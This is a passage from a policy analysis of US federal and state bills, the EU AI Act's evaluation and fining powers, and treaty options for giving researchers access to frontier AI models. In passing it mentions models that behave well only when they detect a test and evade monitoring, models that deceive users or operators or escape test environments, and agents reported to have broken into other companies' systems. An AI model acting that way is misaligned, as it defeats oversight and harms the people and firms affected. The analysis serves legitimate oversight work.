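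Section 8 would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not repeat its June 2026 letter to Anthropic on that ground, though it might find another ground. The definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party a model mainly for evaluation, so an order that suspended only deployment would leave the university team's access intact, unlike the June controls.

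### What would a refusal cost?

If a very large developer refused to let its verifier see a new model for 45 days, it would face a penalty of up to $45 million, because the maximum is $1 million per violation and each day counts as a separate violation. That is 0.9% of $5 billion, the three-year revenue at which the top tier begins.

The percentage understates the burden of the fine on a company of that size. A developer at the threshold takes in about $205 million in 45 days, so the $45 million fine would take 22% of its revenue for the period. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, the fine would take 0.7% of the roughly $6.2 billion it takes in over the same period. If refusing let that developer launch a few weeks before a rival, the fine would be a small part of the cost of the launch. The fine would deter the smallest companies in the top tier but probably not the largest,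 whose models matter most.

A court could impose more than $1 million a day if it treated each refused request as a separate violation. A developer that refused requests for the weights, the training records and an interview with staff might then owe $3 million a day. But $1 million is the maximum for each violation, so a judge could also impose far less. In the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the same sum is the minimum. The FRONTIER Act is much harsher on a developer that defies an emergency order, with penalties of up to $10 million a day (or $450 million over 45 days) and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

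The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which matters more than the fine because a rich company can pay a fine and keep breaking the law. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and a judge can keep raising the daily penalty until it complies or, in extreme cases, jail the people responsible.

A verifier cannot seek the injunction itself. It may only refer a violation to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who have opted in to receive referrals. Those state officials could also sue, which would help if the federal government were unwilling to confront a favoured company, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. For emergency orders, the bill requires the court to grant an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm. This requirement does not extend to access disputes, so the government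 might have to prove that a few weeks' delay does real damage. A verifier with a permanent mandate could tolerate weeks of argument, but they could take up half of a three-month research project.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no injunction clause. Its ban on deployment puts direct pressure on a company about to launch a product, but less on one willing to keep its model in-house.

### Public or private testers?

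Sexton sees government testing as the simpler arrangement. Officials can use classified information about weapons more easily than a private firm can, and the developer does not pay them. But agencies can take years to make decisions, while new models appear every few months, and giving release decisions to the executive branch exposes those decisions to White House interference. Private verifiers could be quicker and less political, but they may approve models without real scrutiny because the companies they examine pay them.

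The FRONTIER Act is meant to correct this incentive through the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to act. But a separate clause weakens this correction by protecting licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A verifier would therefore worry mainly about the Under Secretary, who is appointed by a political appointee. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were really independent.

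Government testing offers a clearinghouse deeper access than private verification, but with more secrecy. Private verification would produce more that the public could read, though under both bills someone other than the clearinghouse would choose the questions.

### California, New York and Illinois

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires developers to give outside testers access to their models.

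*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. The report adds that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Without access to a model, an official can check whether a company's documents are consistent with each other, but not whether the model behaves as they describe.

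Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Of the three laws, it comes closest to compelling access, because auditors must see inside the company to do their job. But the audit requirement does not let a university apply for access to pursue its own research question.

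Congress may override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). An accompanying document from Trahan's office described the three states' laws as "federalized". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the federal duties the draft would have created in their place: transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification.

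The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws this provision targets. A state might argue that an obligation already in force is not "new", but the summary would weaken that argument in court. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, welcomed the narrower override of state law and the strong auditing provisions but asked for improvements.

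This version would have prevented a state from building a compulsory clearinghouse for research on catastrophic risk, because Section 9 expressly covers any state requirement to give access to a model or its weights for an outside evaluation of such risks. A state could apparently still require access for research on other subjects, such as discrimination. It could also set conditions on its own purchases, so California, for example, could refuse to buy from a developer that turned researchers away.

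Opinion in Congress then shifted. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three main frontier bills under consideration in early December would override stronger state laws. One of them is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Obernolte has not formally joined it, so the bill may have lost its leading Republican because of the change. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July version, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it will expire when this Congress ends in January.

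### The autumn 2026 proposals

In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, also a Republican, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were considering a duty of care requiring developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. They were also considering a federal power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge those decisions in court. The bill would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators never published a text.

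Klobuchar and Cruz disagreed over who should run the tests. She wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models, while he later spoke of "independent judges". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. A company could perhaps satisfy such a request with its own test results, which would leave the secretary no better informed than under President Biden's 2023 reporting order.

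Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the Senate bill the most likely vehicle for action that year but predicted it would face difficulties. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that by September 29 it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the election, and that President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris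 Lehane, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside audits. It was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of this kind.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of Thune's talks and published her own six-point framework on October 7. Under it, NIST would set safety standards, government and third-party testers would examine models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A committee aide suggested that people with national security expertise would test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers might examine whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments.

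That division would suit the university team, because its work on how retraining changes a model's behaviour doesn't require weapons secrets. But the framework is not a bill, and it leaves enforcement undecided. The framework matters mostly because the Democrats take control of the Senate in January and Cantwell may chair the committee again.

Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill of its own, which Politico published on October 16. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator if the payment did not depend on the result. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and no other agency could suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026) describes the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

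The main complaint about testing was that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The objection is serious because a developer choosing among unlicensed evaluators has reason to prefer a lenient one. Requiring a court's approval is easier to defend, since the June export controls showed what an official can do without it, although a judge might move too slowly in an emergency. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the draft's override of state laws, which it called "not precise enough", but did not promise to rewrite the rules for evaluators.

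Two more bills appeared in the week of December 4, and Hashim and colleagues consider them the strongest yet. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the checks. It is the clearest American proposal to make testing a condition of release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used even internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which comes close to a condition of building. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

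The White House's "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to Hashim and colleagues. The companies had already promised an outside auditor in the September accord, but neither the promise nor the deadline has the force of a statute.

### How much of an audit should the public see?

The proposals also conflict over publication. The September accord sends the auditor's reports to a committee of the company's board. The Hawley-Blumenthal program would keep its tests classified and report the results to the developer. Sexton wants evaluations to be as transparent as practicable. The evaluators who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want full control over what they write.

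The FRONTIER Act takes a middle position. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving an assessment. Section 5(m) allows redactions only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, privacy or the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". The developer must describe in the public copy what is missing and why. The government can see the full report, but the public cannot get it through the Freedom of Information Act.

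The exception for risk-prevention mechanisms could let the developer redact much of the report, because those mechanisms are what a verifier assesses. Suppose the verifier finds that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, and explains how the company's monitoring missed this. The developer could publish the conclusion but redact the explanation, which other researchers would need in order to check the finding. The redaction might well be justified, since the explanation could also help someone evade the monitoring.

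The developer first decides what to redact, and the verifier that wrote the report has no formal way to object. Only the Under Secretary, the attorney general and participating state attorneys general can start a review, which the Under Secretary must finish within 30 days. A developer that redacted too much would breach the publication duty and could face the usual fine of up to $1 million a day.

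Secrecy can help the verifier, since staff may speak more freely if they don't expect their words to be published. But it also makes Bullock's worry about cheap, lenient auditors harder to address, because nobody outside government can compare the auditors' work. Letting the verifier challenge redactions would be a modest improvement. Approved researchers could also read the withheld sections under a confidentiality agreement, which would help them check the verifier's work but not do their own research.

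### Could a verifier bring in the university team?

Section 5(d) of the FRONTIER Act lets a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment to "an organization with specialized expertise". A university laboratory that studies how retraining changes models would fit that description. Its work could be part of the assessment if the verifier asked whether the developer's safety training survives later modification. Reports are due at least every six months, which would leave time for a three-month study.

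The first difficulty is that the team cannot apply to anyone and the verifier has to choose it. The verifier must list its proposed subcontractors in its licensing plan. It loses its licence if it departs from that plan in a way that materially impairs its work, so it might hesitate to add an unplanned experiment. It also remains fully responsible for what the team does. Most verifiers would probably prefer a specialist firm that answers the question they set.

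The team would also have to be independent of the industry. Conflict-of-interest rules also apply to subcontractors, and many AI researchers have received money or computing credits from the leading developers or have former colleagues there. The Under Secretary's rules might exclude the people who know these models best.

Even if the team got through, a developer might dispute its right of access. Section 5(e) gives access to "an IVO", which means a licensed organisation. A subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the verifier, which suggests that it inherits the verifier's rights, but the clause's heading and the rest of its text mention only obligations. A university's insurers would also care whether the protection from lawsuits extends to subcontractors, which is unclear because it covers a licensed verifier and does not mention them.

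Publication is the biggest problem, because the bill gives a subcontractor no right to write a separate paper. The team's results would become part of the verifier's report, and the developer would publish the redacted copy. The team could argue that a blanket ban on publishing is not "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets, as section 5(e) requires, but it could not sue. It would need the attorney general or a state to bring the case.

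Subcontracting could therefore bring the team's skills into an audit, but it would not provide the access to pursue its own question and publish the answer. For that, the law would have to name researchers as a separate class. An amendment to section 5 might read:

> For a project that the Under Secretary has approved, a very large frontier developer shall grant a qualified researcher the access that subsection (e) requires for an IVO, including the ability to modify an isolated copy of a frontier model. A qualified researcher may publish the results, subject only to redactions that subsection (m) permits.

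Congress would have to define "qualified researcher", set a deadline for deciding applications, and allow approved projects to fall outside the definition of "assessment", which covers only a developer's management of catastrophic risk. It should also state that retraining the isolated copy does not make a university a frontier developer. It would need to add the new duty to the list in section 5(p), so that a developer that refused the team access would face the same daily fine and risk of an injunction as one that refused access to its own verifier.

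## What does the EU AI Act allow?

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to a frontier model, appoint outside experts to test it and fine a developer that refuses. No American law in force gives officials comparable powers. But the experts work for the Commission on questions it chooses, and independent researchers have no right to apply for access. The Act probably also excludes the unreleased model that the university team wants to study.

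The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026, and exercises them through its AI Office. They cover "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act places extra duties on the most capable models, which it describes as having "systemic risk", and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one. Full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

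### From documents to tests

The Commission would normally start with a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the amended Act (European Commission online edition), it may ask for the technical documents that developers have to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent.

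In an evaluation, the Commission tests the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office may do so to check compliance if its requests have not produced enough information. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, which does not require a prior request.

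The risk ground suits research better than the compliance ground, which would require the Commission to suspect, or at least want to check, a particular breach. For example, a study of whether retraining makes a model deceive its users is relevant to loss of control, which the EU's code of practice for these models treats as a systemic risk.

A scientific panel of outside experts can prompt the Commission to evaluate a model by issuing a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes. The Commission does not have to act on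 an alert, and it can open a risk evaluation without one.

The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, if the panel needs it for its own tasks. This helps researchers who are already members. A university team with worrying evidence could send it to a panel member it knows, but the team has no right to a panel vote on an alert.

### How deep the access can go

Article 92 mentions access through APIs (interfaces that let software send requests to a model) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

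To get access, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set minimum standards for speed and capacity, so a developer could not comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. The access has to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. It may include:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
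- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it;
- everything that the developer's own employees can reach.

The regulation describes the possible access as "not limited to" employee-level access, so access can go beyond that level. The regulation doesn't mention retraining, and modifying a system's state during an interaction most naturally means changing its activations or the contents of a conversation without changing its weights. But developers' engineers routinely retrain models, so employee-level access should cover what the university team wants to do. This gives the team a firmer basis for its work than the FRONTIER Act's access clause does.

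Developers must also make sure that no technical or other constraints materially impede the evaluation. A developer could breach this duty by leaving its safety filters on or capping prompts at a few hundred a day.

The Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that could track the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next version to pass them, or work out what the Commission suspects. However, session logs also help a host notice someone copying the weights. With these logs off, protection against theft would depend mostly on the evaluators' own security.

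A developer might argue in court that the Commission has exceeded its powers under the Act, since Article 92 names only APIs and source code. The article's phrase "further appropriate technical means" probably covers the weights, and an evaluator often can't investigate deception without them. It less clearly covers the servers and internal systems around a model. No court has ruled on either point.

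### Can the Commission test an unreleased model?

The Act's definitions make it doubtful that the Commission can evaluate models before release, although some press reports, including Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, say it can. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as the annotated text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* notes. The Act also defines a provider, its term for a developer, as someone who places a model on the market. A company still training a model could therefore argue that the Commission has nothing to evaluate yet.

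The Commission could argue that the Act applies to models before their launch. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and this duty would make little sense if the Act applied only after launch. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including measures that keep a model off the market. And "development" is arguably over once a model is finished and only waiting for its launch date.

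A duty to notify does not create a duty to give access, and an implementing regulation cannot change a definition in the Act. The interim measures could also be challenged, because the Act's rules on models include no power to impose them. Article 101 required the Commission to set procedures for fines, and a developer could argue that blocking a launch goes well beyond procedure. A developer could also release its model in the United States first and keep it out of Europe for months.

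The university team could therefore use Article 92 only for a model that is already on sale in the EU. That would still allow much of its research, since developers sell access to models whose internals outsiders have never seen. But the team could not use the article to find a dangerous flaw before the public began using the model.

### The fine for refusing access

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company of roughly that size that shut out its verifier for 45 days would risk $45 million. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum under Article 101 is €15 million, which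 is 5% of turnover for a developer with €300 million.

The fine could be much lower, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the refusal and keep the fine proportionate. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This process might take years, but researchers on a three-month project need an answer within weeks.

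Daily penalties would put more pressure on a developer that is stalling. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in passing, but gives the Commission power to impose only fines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €6.8 million a day for the developer with €50 billion in turnover. However, these penalties apply to AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, not to the model itself.

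The AI Office's other new powers over such systems are also stronger than its powers over models. It can copy records, question staff, order access to a system, appoint outside experts and enter business premises, though only those in the EU. An evaluator might learn a lot about a model by examining a product built on it, but the developer could object that a power to examine a chatbot does not extend to retraining the underlying model.

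### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can carry out an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 68*, these experts must have expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, the implementing regulation requires it to consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the developer under evaluation, or with any other developer, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. A contract does not automatically exclude an expert, so academics who hold free credits or research seats from a developer could still qualify. An organisation that a developer pays to test its models would have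 more difficulty. If Apollo Research finishes its four months at OpenAI in the spring of 2027, that work would count against it until at least the spring of 2028.

The Commission must also consider whether an expert has done evaluations for it before. This makes it harder for an expert to become dependent on Commission work, but it could count against the few laboratories with real experience.

The Commission can appoint an expert in three ways. It can issue a call for expressions of interest to build a standing list, from which it may later pick experts without another selection procedure. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Or it can buy the work through ordinary public procurement.

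The panel is the only one of these pools known to exist. Most of its 60 members work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and they include Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage, who both helped write proposals for outside access to models. The European Commission's (2025) call for panel members is a likely template for a standing list. It offered 24-month terms, provided for a reserve list and allowed the Commission to remove members who breached professional secrecy.

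A developer may object to an appointed expert by submitting "reasoned observations" that the expert fails one of the three criteria. The regulation does not provide for pausing the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this failure. It may also dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or whose security measures have lapsed. A developer therefore has much less influence over who tests its model than OpenAI had when it chose its four embedded assessors.

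### What the experts and the Commission must keep secret

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act lets fewer people see more sensitive information. Authorities can see the full technical documentation. Companies that build on a model get a smaller set of information, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Researchers have no category of their own, so they see what the public sees.

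Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. The duty does not expire. It has an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include exercising freedom of expression and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. An expert who discovered that a company had lied about a dangerous model might rely on this exception, but relying on it to publish an ordinary scientific paper would be risky.

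Authorities may also request only "strictly necessary" data, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*. The implementing regulation applies the same rule to outside experts. This is sensible for security but would hamper science, because the university team could not keep its recordings of a model's internal states to reanalyse later, and other researchers could not use them to check its results.

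Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union adds a duty of professional secrecy, which continues after a person leaves the job. The article applies to EU officials, and the implementing regulation extends the duty to the experts. In *Bank Austria v Commission* (2006), the EU's General Court held that the duty covers information if only a limited number of people know it, disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake objectively deserves protection. The court added that a company fined for breaking competition law had no such interest in hiding the details of what it did.

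By analogy, a developer would have a weak claim to secrecy over the finding that its model deceives users, at least if the deception broke the Act, but a strong claim over the training method that caused the deception. The team's paper would probably contain both, and the Commission would decide what the team could publish.

The developer gets more access to the Commission's case file than the public does. Once it has received preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, it may see every document those findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually read the documents without redactions, though the Commission may withhold some in exceptional circumstances. These advisers may use what they read only in the case and related proceedings. If they join the developer or a competitor within three years after the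 investigation, they must tell the Commission.

EU law therefore already has a procedure for showing a company's secrets to named outsiders under strict terms. The procedure protects a developer's right to defend itself, and academics cannot invoke it. If the Commission relied on the university team's results in its findings, the developer would read them before other scientists did.

The Commission may disclose information that a company calls confidential only during proceedings that could end in a fine, and only if the information is not really secret or there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision and release the information a week or more later. Only the Commission can start this process, and the process does not apply to an evaluation that leads to no proceedings.

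### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them.

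Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Under the Digital Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may decline a simple request but must not give a false answer. Article 91 has no separate category for simple requests, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer for ignoring a request, so the title probably does not make a reply optional.

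The Commission's public tone hardened after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their house in order. He added that the Commission could evaluate models and "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall them (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On October 9, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control.

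*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three advocacy groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.

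By early December there were no public reports of an evaluation under Article 92, a qualified alert or a fine. The Commission could be running an evaluation in confidence, so this is weak evidence of inaction. In preparation, it has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, and the European AI Office has invited registrations for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. But nobody yet knows whether a developer would hand over its weights, or how long a dispute over access would last.

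### How close is the standing list to a clearinghouse?

Suppose the three academics answer a call for expressions of interest and join a standing list. They have shown their expertise, declared their interests and satisfied the Commission that their university can protect secrets. A clearinghouse would vet them in much the same way, but it would then ask what they wanted to study, whereas the Commission would contact them if it needed them.

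The team might wait a long time, because the Commission would first have to decide that a particular model needed an evaluation, and then choose the team over its own staff, the panel's members and commercial testing firms. The team cannot propose a project, and nobody has to give it reasons if it is never chosen.

If the Commission wanted to know whether the safety training of a model on sale in Europe survives retraining, the team would get very good access. It could work with the weights, without the developer's filters and without the developer logging its work. The regulation sets no maximum length for an evaluation, so the Commission could allow the full three months. The developer could not narrow the questions, and it would risk a very large fine if it refused access.

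The team would then hand its results to the Commission. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation gives experts a right to publish, and the secrecy duties would let them publish only with the Commission's consent. A cautious official would have little reason to consent while proceedings against the developer were possible. Under the limitation rules, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and up to ten if it keeps taking steps in the case.

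The standing list would be a good way to recruit evaluators, and it comes with a stronger power to compel access than any American proposal except perhaps the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. But it gives researchers no way to bring their own questions and publish the answers, which a clearinghouse would need.

### Could the Commission fix this without a new law?

The Commission can adopt two kinds of secondary rule under the Act. Delegated acts can amend or supplement only "non-essential" parts of the Act, and only where the Act delegates that power (Article 290 of the EU Treaty). Implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying the Act (Article 291).

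The Act delegates four powers that concern general-purpose models.

| Provision | What the Commission can change | Possible effect on research access |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | The compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators for systemic risk | More or fewer models open to a risk evaluation |
| Article 52(4) | The criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk | Easier designation of a capable model below the threshold |
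| Article 53(5) | Methods for measuring and calculating what developers document | More comparable documents for the AI Office |
| Article 53(6) | The lists of information owed to authorities and to companies that build on a model | A duty to document outside testing |

Other delegated powers in Article 97 concern high-risk AI systems and the bodies that certify them. All of the Commission's powers under Article 97 last five years from August 2024 (July 2026 for the two that the Omnibus added) and renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. Either institution can revoke a power at any time. A delegated act takes effect only if neither institution objects within three months. Either can extend that period to six months.

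None of the four powers lets the Commission make a developer give outsiders access to its models. At most, the Commission could probably use Article 53(6) to make developers record which researchers asked for access and why any were refused. The AI Office would see this information, which might lead a developer with a poor record to grant more requests, but the developer could still refuse anyone.

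A broader delegation might not be enough either. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders because they involved political choices and interfered with people's rights so much that only the legislature could adopt them. Forcing a company to share its most valuable secrets with private researchers who have their own aims looks like the same kind of choice.

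Implementing acts offer more. Article 92(6) tells the Commission to set the detailed arrangements for evaluations, including how it involves and selects experts. The Commission could amend its implementing regulation, with a vote by a committee of member states, so that:

1. researchers could apply to the standing list at any time;
2. listed experts could propose evaluations, and the AI Office would have to answer within a fixed period and give reasons;
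3. an expert could publish after a security review, as far as Article 78 and the Treaty allow.

The Commission could test the idea without amending anything by inviting proposals in its next call. The university team's question would fit because it concerns a systemic risk. The Commission would have to adopt the proposed evaluation as its own, consult the AI Board and explain to the developer why it needed access to that model.

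This is about as far as an implementing act can go. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about the EU's job-search network, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not amend or supplement it, even in non-essential parts. Article 92 allows evaluations for only two purposes, and neither would cover a team that wanted to study how a model represents grammar or follow up an odd result. The Commission could also decline a proposal that did fit, because the Act provides only that it "may" evaluate a model.

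The Act would therefore have to be amended to give access to researchers who choose their own questions. The Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a right to data from online platforms and leaves the technical details to a delegated act. A similar article in the AI Act would have to define who qualifies, require developers of systemic-risk models to give researchers the same depth of access that experts can get under Article 92, and make refusal punishable under Article 101. It would also need to cover models still in development, which the Act's definition excludes, and give researchers a right to publish that overrides parts of Article 78.

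Only the Commission can formally propose such an amendment, and the Parliament and the Council would both have to agree to it. They can act quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law the following July, days before the rules it postponed would have taken effect. It left Articles 90 to 92 and 101 unchanged. An amendment creating an access right would have no such deadline, so it could take longer. The original AI Act took just over three years.

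## Could an international agreement provide access across borders?

No international agreement in force gives researchers in one country access to a frontier model held in another. Governments have agreed to share testing methods and some information, but developers still decide who gets access. Older treaties on nuclear material and chemical weapons bring foreign inspectors into private plants, so states could in principle do the same for AI. However, those inspectors check whether a state is complying with the treaty rather than pursuing their own research questions.

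### Why a national clearinghouse stops at the border

Suppose the university team is British and the developer keeps its unreleased model on servers in California. Parliament could require any developer that sells in Britain to open its models to approved researchers. International law often lets a state regulate conduct abroad that affects it, but does not let it enforce its laws on another state's territory without that state's consent. British officials could fine the developer's London office or ban its products, but they could not send anyone to the servers without US consent. The London staff might also have no copy of the weights to hand over.

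The European Commission's power to test models depends on the same kind of pressure, but the EU is a market of 450 million people. A small country that banned a leading model would mostly harm its own users.

The developer might also face conflicting orders. If the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use the model, as it did for two Anthropic models in June 2026, the developer could obey a British access order only by breaking American law. Only the United States can remove that obstacle, so even a country with a strong access law would benefit from an agreement.

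### Treaty, executive agreement or memorandum?

Under international law, any written agreement that states intend to be legally binding is a treaty, whatever its title. In American law, the word covers only agreements that go to the Senate, and other binding agreements are called "executive agreements".

| Instrument | Binding between states? | What the United States needs | What Britain needs |
|---|---|---|---|
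| Treaty | Yes | Consent of two-thirds of the senators present | 21 sitting days before Parliament, without objection |
| Executive agreement | Yes | A basis in a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own powers, or a majority vote in both chambers | The same as for a treaty |
| Memorandum | No | No approval, though officials must report significant ones to Congress | No approval |

None of the three automatically puts a duty on a private company. In Britain, a treaty cannot change private rights until Parliament legislates. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty obligation is not enforceable domestic law unless the treaty was meant to have that effect or Congress passes a law to carry it out. The Court added that a presidential memorandum could not replace that law. A president who promised Britain access to American models could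 therefore keep that promise only as far as developers agreed or a statute compelled them.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 is a useful precedent. Before it, American law stopped American technology companies from giving the contents of messages directly to foreign police, who had to send requests through diplomatic channels and wait for months. The Act authorised executive agreements with governments that meet certain standards, and gave Congress 180 days to object to each one. The agreement with Britain, which took effect in October 2022, lifts the American prohibition, but the duty to hand over the messages comes from British law.

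An agreement on models could divide the work in the same way. The United States would exempt approved British research from its export controls, and a British statute would require developers to provide access. Unlike an email provider, a developer could avoid the British duty by keeping an unreleased model out of Britain, so Congress would have to create the duty for that model.

### What the existing agreements provide

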